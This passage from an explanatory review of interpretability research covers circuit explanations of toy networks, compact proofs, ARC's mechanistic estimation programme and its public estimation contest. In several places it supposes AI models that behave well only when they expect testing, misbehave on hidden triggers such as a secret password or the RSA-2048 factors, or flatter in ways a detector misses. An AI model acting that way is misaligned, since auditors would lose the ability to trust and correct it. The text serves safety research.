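Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this is a general problem. They trained very small networks on logical functions of this kind, enumerated the possible explanations, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from a candidate algorithm and searching for it in the network didn't help, because several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit it in several places. Larger networks contain even more candidates.

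Some of these ambiguities matter less when researchers ask a narrower question. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask only whether two models use the same algorithm, without identifying it. They create variants of each model by altering components that play no role in a task, then compare the variants' activations. If the models share an algorithm, variants of one should resemble the other model about as closely as they resemble their own original. They tried the test on networks they had built to solve a task by six known methods, and it distinguished the methods. The average similarity was 0.43 among the four methods that sort numbers, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that count numbers.

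They also tried it on a task of completing sentences with the right person's name. Pairs of models from the same family scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, compared with 0.13 for pairs from two different families. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights appeared to use the same method as one with 160 million. If that result is sound, a person could save work by studying the smaller model to learn how the larger one does this one task.

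In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues propose a standard for choosing between explanations. They apply minimum description length to the model itself, with its behaviour as the data. They fix a tolerance ε and look for the simplest explanation within it, rather than minimising the two-part sum. The explanation must also reproduce, to within ε, each component it covers. In the switch example, an explanation that covered all four units would have to include both algorithms.

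They split the cost of an explanation in two. Representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the components and their wiring, and interpretation cost is the difficulty of relating those components to concepts a person has. Rewriting a model in simpler parts improves the explanation only if

the fall in representation cost ≥ the rise in interpretation cost.

This formula expresses the problem with zip files. A program can compute the left side, but nobody knows how to measure the right side, so Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to models people find easier to interpret. They prove that compression with such a code always improves the explanation. But the proof assumes the link between brevity and readability that researchers would like to establish.

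Small errors in describing a model's components can also add up to a large error in the predicted output. If each of 100 stages enlarges the error it receives by 10% and adds an error of ε, the final error is about 138,000ε. Ameisen and colleagues saw discrepancies grow from layer to layer in practice, so an explanation can describe every component accurately and still predict the output badly.

Gauderis and colleagues also argue that simple decompositions should exist, because any function that a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into small steps whose number grows only as a power of the problem's size. That is true, but a list of every multiplication in the network already meets this condition, so the theorem doesn't show whether any decomposition is short enough for a person to follow.

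### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

Researchers are divided over these results. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They thought that progress had been disappointing and that, without a practical test, researchers can easily fool themselves about how much they understand. They now start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a measurable task that stands in for it. They try the simplest method first, such as reading the model's written reasoning or training a linear probe, and use a complicated method only if it works better. The comparison between dictionaries and probes applied the same test.

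Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse weights, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which gives a sketchy and possibly misleading picture. He compared full understanding to using a debugger, which reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they had made. Full understanding matters most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as with a model that behaves well only because it expects to be tested. Gao also argued that future systems will differ from present ones, and that people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it stops working. He thinks the field has made real progress towards smaller and more faithful circuits. The paper on sparse weights says its "ultimate goal is to fully understand the computations of a model mechanistically."

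Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, instead want a mathematical theory that predicts coarse statistics of training, internal representations and performance. They say the theory should not describe everything, because a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world. They expect it to support the detailed study of mechanisms, much as physics supports biology.

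For models of the size people use, the evidence so far favours the pragmatists. The best graphs of a commercial model satisfied the researchers who made them on a quarter of prompts, and models with readable circuits have at most tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao's best example is the bracket circuit, because understanding it revealed a weakness that ordinary models also have and that nobody had thought to test for. A similar discovery about a disposition in a commercial model would strengthen his case more than shrinking a circuit another 16-fold, provided simpler methods had missed it.

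## Has any trained network been explained completely?

The case for full understanding would be stronger if someone had fully explained even one small network. For several years the usual candidate has been a transformer that learned to add. Researchers can list all its possible inputs and check a proposed explanation against each one.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The model reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It has roughly 226,000 weights, but only 12,769 questions exist, and the researchers trained it on 30% of them. It quickly memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly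 too, a delayed jump called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the model turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The first matrix of weights produces the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention heads and neurons combine these according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

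The final matrices then give every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the maximum. With one frequency, the margin over some wrong answers would be tiny. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of a full turn of 113. The model therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is off by 8 scores 1.4.

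The evidence for this account is strong. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce, with an error of less than 0.55%, the matrix that turns neuron activity into scores. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the model's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which captured 95% of the variance. The model's loss on new questions fell to a fifth of its former value, so the missing 5% had been slightly harming its performance. The model did no better than chance when the five frequencies were removed, and it improved slightly when all the others were removed instead.

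### What the explanation left out

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the account describes what enters and leaves the block of neurons, but not how the neurons compute the output from the input. Researchers had confirmed that step by running the block on every possible input, a check that would work equally well on a block nobody understood.

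By then the algorithm itself had turned out to have a rival. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied transformers whose attention is constant, so that they can only average the two points on the circle. The average lies at the halfway angle, w(a + b)/2, or directly opposite it, and the neurons then double the angle to get w(a + b). In this "pizza" algorithm, the score of an answer c is

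|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

When a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average falls close to the centre, so the first factor is almost zero and that frequency contributes little. The "clock" algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described does not have this weakness.

Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons double the angle. They used a model that adds modulo 59, with 512 neurons. Nearly all the neurons work mainly at one frequency, and each has its own offset φ. A neuron reads the angle θ = w(a + b)/2 shifted by φ, replaces negative values with zero, and writes to the scores with a shift of almost exactly 2φ. The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral, in the way that a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

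∫ max(0, cos(θ + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − wc),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the model needs.

The sum over real neurons differs from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues could also prove a limit on this error from the weights alone, but the proven limits were between 48% and 70%. They also explained why the model's scores fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, although its mechanism was the pizza one. The neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, and this second signal makes up for the weak main signal where a and b are nearly opposite. Researchers were therefore still finding missing parts of the explanation almost two years after the first account, in one of the most closely studied tasks in the field.

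An explanation of one network does not automatically apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, that transformers used far fewer, and that different training settings produced different circuits. The paper proposes a single, more abstract algorithm that covers them all. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks and found that networks that performed equally well could have very different internal solutions. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the familiar sines and cosines in a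 quite different kind of model, which generates pictures of the answer.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that networks that learn multiplication modulo a prime also work by adding on a circle. These networks had seemed to use every frequency at once, which the paper attributes to researchers looking at them in the wrong coordinates. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder of 12 after division by 7. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, the apparently dense pattern became a few frequencies.

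### Proving that a model finds the largest number

A correct explanation of how a network works should make it easier to prove that the network performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much easier in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task called Max-of-4. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

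The mechanism has two steps, attending to large numbers and copying them. The attention head gives each number a score that hardly depends on the order of the numbers. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1, and because attention weights are exponential in the scores, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. If the input is 10, 52, 23, 50, then 52 gets about twelve times the weight of 50, and the other two get almost none. The head then raises each number's output score according to its weight, so 52 gets the highest output score. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

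A proof in this study consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design. The calculation is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations. The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs.

The "cubic" proof avoids most of that work. Take the input 10, 23, 52, 31 and compare the score of some wrong answer with the score of 52. Apart from small effects of order, each of the four numbers adds its own term to the comparison, and the wrong answer scores higher if the total is above zero. Replacing both 10 and 23 with whichever of them has the larger term cannot lower the total, so if the model is right on both 10, 10, 52, 31 and 23, 23, 52, 31, it is also right on the original input. The proof therefore only has to check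 inputs made from the largest number, the last number and one other, and there are only about 64³ such combinations. It assumes the worst case for the effects of order.

"Sub-cubic" proofs can't even go through all these triples. They rely on the details of the mechanism, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants. The table gives the average results for the two other proofs and the best sub-cubic one it is fair to compare them with:

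| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Brute force | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 0.702 | 2^13 |

The last column counts the free numbers that a reader must still look up after accepting the explanation. Brute force provides no explanation, so the reader must look up 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. Using a little understanding of the network makes the proof four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof only sixteen times shorter and lowers the bound by another 25 points.

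### Why short proofs lose accuracy

The models perform the same whichever proof is used, but a shorter proof can rule out fewer failures, and it has to count an input as a failure whenever it can't rule one out. The cubic proof counts an input as a failure if the model fails on any simpler related input, even if the model gets the original input right.

Sub-cubic proofs also have to consider parts of the model separately. Suppose one part contributes y to the margin of the right answer and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The true total is always 0. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets a lower bound of −10, because it adds 0 from the first part to −10 from the second, as if y could have two values at once. Someone who knows that both parts depend on y can move the shared portion from one to the other before taking the worst cases, which raises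 the bound to 0. Without this step, the proven accuracy of the sub-cubic proof in the table falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

Such tricks don't help with what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. In the matrix that determines attention, one pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like noise. This matrix is the product of four others, and simplifying each of them, by keeping its main pattern and setting a limit on the remainder, would save operations. The remainders are small and mostly cancel in the real model, but nobody has a short explanation of why, so the proof has to allow for them reinforcing one another as much as possible. The resulting limit is orders of magnitude above the real error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

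A rough calculation shows how quickly the worst-case error outgrows the typical error as matrices are multiplied. Multiplying four matrices with an inner width of 32 means adding up 32³ = 32,768 products for every entry of the result. If each product is +1 or −1 at random, the sum has a typical size of about 181. In the worst case it is 32,768, which is 181 times as large. Each further multiplication widens the gap by a factor of √32, or nearly 6. At a width of 4,096, which is common in language models, that factor is 64. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up.

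Their proofs of a given length were also tighter for models whose attention was closer to the single main pattern. The size of a provable guarantee can therefore serve as a test of how faithful an explanation is. But the study covers only a toy task and a network without neuron blocks, and the researchers learned nothing surprising about the models from the proofs. They also never found a computationally efficient way to handle the copying step.

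The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the study, took it as a reason to give up on proof for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that it is generally hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, everyone expects a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, because no known pattern favours any digit, but nobody has proved it. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way, treating the unexplained parts as random until somebody points out a pattern in them. On the Max-of-4 model, ARC's estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. However, the estimate guarantees nothing, and it could miss a pattern that somebody has hidden in the unexplained parts, such as a secret password.

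### Counting surprise

Without proof, researchers need another way to tell whether an explanation is complete. ARC's answer, surprise accounting, is a relative of minimum description length. It adds up two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left over given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation assumes, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those coincidences.

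ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and looks random, yet outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit to the explanation, but an OR gate outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs, so the surprise of each case falls to 0.415 bits and the total to about 107. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE. Checking this takes 23 yes-or-no observations about matching gates and leaves no surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

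For a trained network, ARC compares the total number of bits an explanation needs with the number of bits of optimisation used to choose the weights. Picking the best of 1,024 random candidates, for example, is ten bits of optimisation. If the explanation needs no more bits than the optimisation supplied, there is no reason to expect a better one, and ARC counts the network as fully understood.

### The smallest networks that nobody understands

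In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand networks fully. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. The largest one that ARC says it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

That model belongs to a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a handful of hidden neurons h after each:

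new h = max(0, A h + u x),

where x is the latest number, A is a matrix and u a list of weights. After the last number, another matrix turns h into a score for each position.

The smallest network in the family that ARC describes has two neurons and 10 parameters, and it picks out the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC found ideal weights by hand, all +1 or −1. After a network with these weights reads x and then y, one neuron holds max(0, y − x) and the other holds max(0, x − y). The first position gets the score y − x, which is positive exactly when x is smaller. The trained weights do nearly the same thing. For any inputs, the difference between the two scores follows one of six linear formulas. In two of these, the coefficients of x and y have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of one in 13,000,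 very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

This explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the easy cases and 22 for the two close matches. Training plausibly needed about that much optimisation, so ARC considers the model fully understood. The ten weights themselves take 320 bits, at 32 bits each.

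The 32-parameter model uses four neurons to do the same task for three numbers, and it is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking its linear formulas one by one would take too many bits. ARC instead used approximate symmetries. Parts of the model nearly mirror one another, so a single check covers several cases. This let ARC estimate the model's accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does, and gave it enough insight to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate. ARC is less sure that this explanation is complete.

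The next model that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The analysis of this model stalled, but part of how it works is clear. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep a running maximum. At each step, neuron 2 adds up the previous values of both neurons, and neuron 4 subtracts that sum from the new input, x, and replaces a negative result with zero. If the sum was M, the largest number so far, the new values are M and max(0, x − M), which add up to the larger of M and x. Two other neurons track the maximum with one recent number left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it.

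ARC used this principle to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But the trained model has only 16 neurons, and most of those ARC couldn't explain are densely connected to one another and match nothing in the handmade network. Small errors in describing the first few neurons also grow as the description covers more of them. ARC therefore has no good mechanistic estimate of the trained model's accuracy, meaning one computed from its weights rather than from sampled runs. ARC says that even matching the efficiency of sampling on this model would be a major breakthrough.

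Readers on the forum LessWrong took up the challenge. One described the activity of four neurons very accurately (an R² of 0.992) using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. This describes what the neurons track but only partly explains how the weights make them do it, and most of the other neurons remained unexamined. Martin Keane found that the model becomes 100% accurate if all inputs except the two largest are set to zero, that it behaves quite differently depending on which of those two comes first, and that removing almost any neuron seriously damages it. Once he knew which neurons were active at each step, he could treat the rest of the calculation as linear. An ARC researcher thought he was getting close, but asked him to deduce such patterns from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane posted further work but doubted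 that it met the brief, and neither reader reported the estimate that ARC had asked for.

### Does size make things worse?

ARC considers full understanding of such models practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. If a team of specialists cannot fully explain a model with 432 parameters, a complete explanation of a language model with several billion looks hopeless, since it contains at least as much to explain. It is less clear that the partial descriptions auditors need are also out of reach, because some regularities may appear only in larger networks.

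In January 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they had tried to explain small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They easily understood the networks without a hidden layer, but could not make sense of those with even one. They later moved on to language models and made more progress. They saw a general pattern in which the neuron blocks of small networks trained on real data are hard to analyse, while parts of more sophisticated networks can be understood.

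One possible reason is that a tiny network has no spare neurons. Nearly every neuron mattered in Keane's experiments, so each probably does several jobs, whereas a larger network has room to give those jobs to separate neurons. Another possible reason is that an average over many parts can be simple even when the parts are complicated. The integral that Yip and colleagues found is an approximation that improves with width. If the neurons are evenly spaced, doubling their number halves the provable bound on the error. ARC is pursuing a similar idea through a public contest to estimate the average output of networks with random weights (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

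Tiny models also differ from large ones in the kind of behaviour to be explained. The task "find the second-largest number" defines the right output for every input, so researchers know from the start what the mechanism has to compute. Nobody has an equally exact definition of flattery, and a language model's tendency to flatter may depend on concepts that no network with 432 parameters could represent.

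## Can an explanation too long for people to read still replace testing?

The attempts at full explanation described so far all aimed at an account that a person could follow. ARC, which set the AlgZoo challenge, has dropped that aim. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, provided that an algorithm can use it to estimate how the network behaves. Such an explanation isn't a compressed description, but an auditor could use it to estimate, for example, how often a model does something catastrophic when the event is too rare for tests to catch.

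### A lock that almost never opens

A six-digit combination lock might open on one of its million combinations or on none. If one works, an inspector who tries 10,000 combinations at random still has a 99% chance of missing it.

The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. If each trial succeeds with a small probability p, the success rate in N trials has a mean squared error of about p/N. Guessing that the lock can't open, without running any trials, has a squared error of p². Sampling is more accurate than this guess only if N is greater than 1/p, which here is a million trials.

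If an X-ray of the lock shows that it opens only when the first digit is 8, the inspector can ignore nine-tenths of the combinations. ARC gives an example with a much larger saving. Suppose a program that checks a model's outputs reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Finding one by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million in total.

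The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimator needs evidence from the network's structure that they are independent.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared ways to estimate how often a small transformer would produce a particular rare token. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates it to the rare event. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling still has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, which may be very hard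 in a dangerous model.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since stated its hope as a more precise claim, the matching sampling principle. A model M with parameters θ takes a context c and a random input x, and outputs a number, which could be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. An estimator G has to work out the average output over all x. It receives θ, c, a tolerance ε and some advice π, which is the explanation. The advice can't be longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ.

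The estimator's computing budget is roughly the time it takes to run the model 1/ε² times. Its error must be no larger than that of 1/ε² random samples, on average over random contexts:

average over c of (G − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x).

For example, if ε is 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the model and must be at least as accurate as an estimate from 10,000 samples. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator that can do this for all parameter settings, given suitable advice.

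The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it deduces its answer from the model's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this, but illustrates it with a model whose structure, as far as anyone has explained it, suggests an average output of 0. Suppose the estimator runs this model on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2^n, because it has no structural reason to stop assuming an average of 0 for the untested inputs. This caution matters for auditing, even though the answer looks perverse, because a deceptive model could behave well on every input an auditor tries and badly on others.

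ARC's first version of the principle had no context, which left an obvious loophole. The advice could be the average output itself, and the estimator could repeat it. Adding the context c closes the loophole because the advice has to be fixed before anyone draws c. A context of 100 bits has more than 10^30 possible values, so the advice can't contain an answer for each one.

Another revision addresses how to find the advice, which an auditor can't use until someone has found it. In this "train and explain" version, a second algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation as the model learns. It may take no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, the total computing time would double.

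ARC aims only to match sampling because some behaviour has no further explanation. For example, suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect its output, and that by chance it outputs 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases. The advice identifies the bits that matter, so the estimator can check all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer. A sampler would need about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50%. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half the cases and assume that the others split evenly. Its mean squared error is then typically a quarter of the sampler's, a modest gain. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

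### Do striking patterns always have reasons?

The matching sampling principle relies on an older idea, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the no-coincidence principle. It holds that if a calculation has a result that would be wildly unlikely by chance, there is a reason for it. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the example of simulated billiard balls. If they spend more time on one side of the table than a simple analysis predicts, physicists expect a better analysis to show why. Christiano argues that people have eventually found such an explanation in essentially every case. Machine learning is an exception so far, because anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but nobody can derive that rate from its weights.

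ARC's Eric Neyman gave the idea a precise form in 2025, in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle*. In a reversible circuit, every output comes from exactly one input. If a random reversible circuit takes in 60 bits and puts out 60, about a trillion of its inputs end in 20 zeros, and by chance about a million of those should produce outputs that also end in 20 zeros. It would be astonishing if none did. The conjecture, which is unproven and covers circuits of every size, is that there is a fast checking program that accepts some reasonably short piece of advice for each circuit where none do, but accepts no advice at all for at least 99% of random circuits. Advice that the program accepts would therefore point to something special about the circuit, though it needn't prove that the circuit has no such inputs.

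The conjecture is compatible with computational irreducibility because it is about patterns across a huge number of outcomes, while irreducibility is about the work needed to find one particular outcome. In Rule 30, for example, there is a short proof of what share of cells will be black from a random start, even though there is no known shortcut for finding the colour of a single cell. If something like the conjecture holds for trained networks, a model that almost never deceives anyone has a checkable reason for that, even if each of its long answers can be found only by running it. That reason could be billions of symbols long, so Wolfram may still be right that no human-level explanation exists.

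The explanation could also be impossible to find. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives the researcher Mike Winer's own view of the programme, discusses indistinguishability obfuscation. This scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. Most cryptographers think this is possible. A scrambled program still has an explanation, because whoever scrambled it could reveal the original and the random numbers they used, and anyone could then repeat the scrambling to check. But someone who has only the finished code can't work this out. Winer proposes watching the training and recording each new structure as it forms, which an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights can't do.

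### Estimating a random network from its weights

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that takes a network with random weights and estimates its average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network. The network is a multilayer perceptron, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with zero.

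The algorithm passes statistics rather than inputs through the layers. Suppose the total signal reaching a neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the neuron sets negative values to zero, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, each multiplied by a weight, so its average total is the same weighted sum of their averages. Repeating this for each layer gives a rough answer.

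The rough answer leaves out the relationships between neurons. Two neurons that receive the same inputs may rise and fall together, which affects how widely their sum varies in the next layer. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how three neurons vary together in ways that covariances don't capture. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 33,000 variances and covariances, and 2.8 million third-order cumulants, so the available computing power limits how many the algorithm can track. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its total roughly follows a bell curve and the first few orders of cumulants are enough.

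For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster. ARC tested the algorithm on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best versions beat sampling across compute budgets spanning a factor of ten million, and sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

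The advantage was greater for rare events. With the arithmetic needed for N samples, the algorithm could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. For example, the arithmetic for a million samples could be enough to estimate the probability of an event that happens once in 100 million runs. But the algorithm often took longer than sampling, because ARC hadn't optimised it for computer hardware. Its running time also grows faster with depth than sampling's does.

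ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to several classic mathematical problems. One is to draw k random planes through the centre of a sphere, pick a side of each, and find what fraction of the sphere lies on the chosen side of all of them. The answer would be 1/2^k if the planes were independent, but it depends on the angles between them. For example, if the arrows perpendicular to two planes, pointing to their chosen sides, are 60 degrees apart, the shared region is a third of the sphere rather than a quarter. ARC's method adds one plane at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information most useful for the final answer. A similar method counts the solutions of random logic puzzles. In both problems, ARC roughly matches or beats sampling. It is further behind on the permanent, a sum over all the ways to pick one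 entry from each row and column of a grid without using a row or column twice.

### A public contest

In May 2026, ARC invited the public to improve on its method for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants write a program that reads a network's weights and estimates the average outputs of its final layer within a fixed budget of arithmetic. They may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected that the best method would not use sampling. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with ARC, compares the estimates with averages from running the network a very large number of times.

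In the first main phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. The published entries, which a contestant writing as jamesrahenry reviewed in August, went against ARC's expectation. The best published methods ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. Doubling an input to these networks doubles the output, so only the input's direction matters, and several teams used the same set of 66,048 directions spread very evenly over a sphere. Another team took a standard formula-based method and replaced all its approximations with the true values, which no real entry could know. Even then, the method would have placed only about fifth.

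Two teams also found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times better, but nobody could derive this number. If the no-coincidence principle is right, there is a reason this number works, but many motivated people with AI assistants didn't find it.

Whether formulas beat sampling depends on the network's width and depth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, formulas stopped beating sampling at about 24 layers when the network was 64 neurons wide, but only beyond 48 layers when it was 1,024 wide. The contest's networks were almost exactly at the point where the two methods tie, so the contest's outcome doesn't contradict ARC's result for wide, shallow networks.

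The published methods may not be the best ones, either. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) cites a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had scored better than his own, nearly all without a public explanation. But not every high score was meaningful, and the organisers removed two entries with implausibly good results. In mid-August, contestants were still waiting for scores on 50 networks that the organisers had kept hidden.

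The second phase uses wider, shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives a closing date of 17 October 2026, so there is no final result yet. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), takes a weighted average of a formula's estimate (75%) and a sampled estimate (25%). It reports a result about 25% better than its baseline on the public test networks.

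### From random weights to learned ones

A random network has no dispositions worth auditing. ARC studies random networks because every model starts out as one, and it hopes to update its estimates at each step of training. Doing so is much harder than making estimates for a random network, because training can make a few high-order cumulants important.

For example, suppose three signals are each +1 or −1, the first two are coin tosses, and the third is always the product of the first two. Any two of the signals are independent, so their means and covariances match those of three separate coin tosses. But the product of all three is always +1. If a model misbehaves only when that product is −1, it never misbehaves, yet an estimator that tracks only pairs will estimate that it misbehaves half the time. The same can happen with ten signals. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 × 10^17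 groups of ten, far too many to check, but a few words of advice could identify the group that matters.

ARC suggests that the advice might be a compression of the weights. If training has put structure into a network, a shorter program should be able to rebuild the weights quickly. An estimator designed for random networks might then work on the shorter program, which has no obvious structure left. ARC's approach would then return to compressed descriptions, but ones written for a machine. The idea needs more work because, as ARC later pointed out, the structure might lie in something the model computes from its weights rather than in the weights themselves.

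ARC's most advanced attempt to handle learned weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. The advice can hold all the statistics the estimator needs, but computing an answer from them requires summing an infinite series. ARC can do this by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. In late 2025 it was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

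ARC's Winer admits that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Mechanistic estimates can't yet replace any testing of the trained models that auditors care about.

### What the estimator would still need

Even a perfect estimator can estimate only what somebody has specified. Estimating how often a model flatters its users requires a program that recognises flattery, and a capable model might learn to flatter in ways the program misses. ARC hopes to detect when an output looks good for an unusual reason. Winer says that he can't begin to explain how this would work and that the idea is mostly on hold.

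The auditor also has to specify the inputs. ARC considers a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. No tester can currently produce that input, but someone might one day, so ARC wants its estimates to cover such inputs. For ordinary conversations, the auditor needs facts that no analysis of a model's weights can reveal, such as how often people ask for homework help. Winer would learn these from samples, since nature, unlike a model, hasn't been trained to deceive. That reasoning is less reassuring when users are deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

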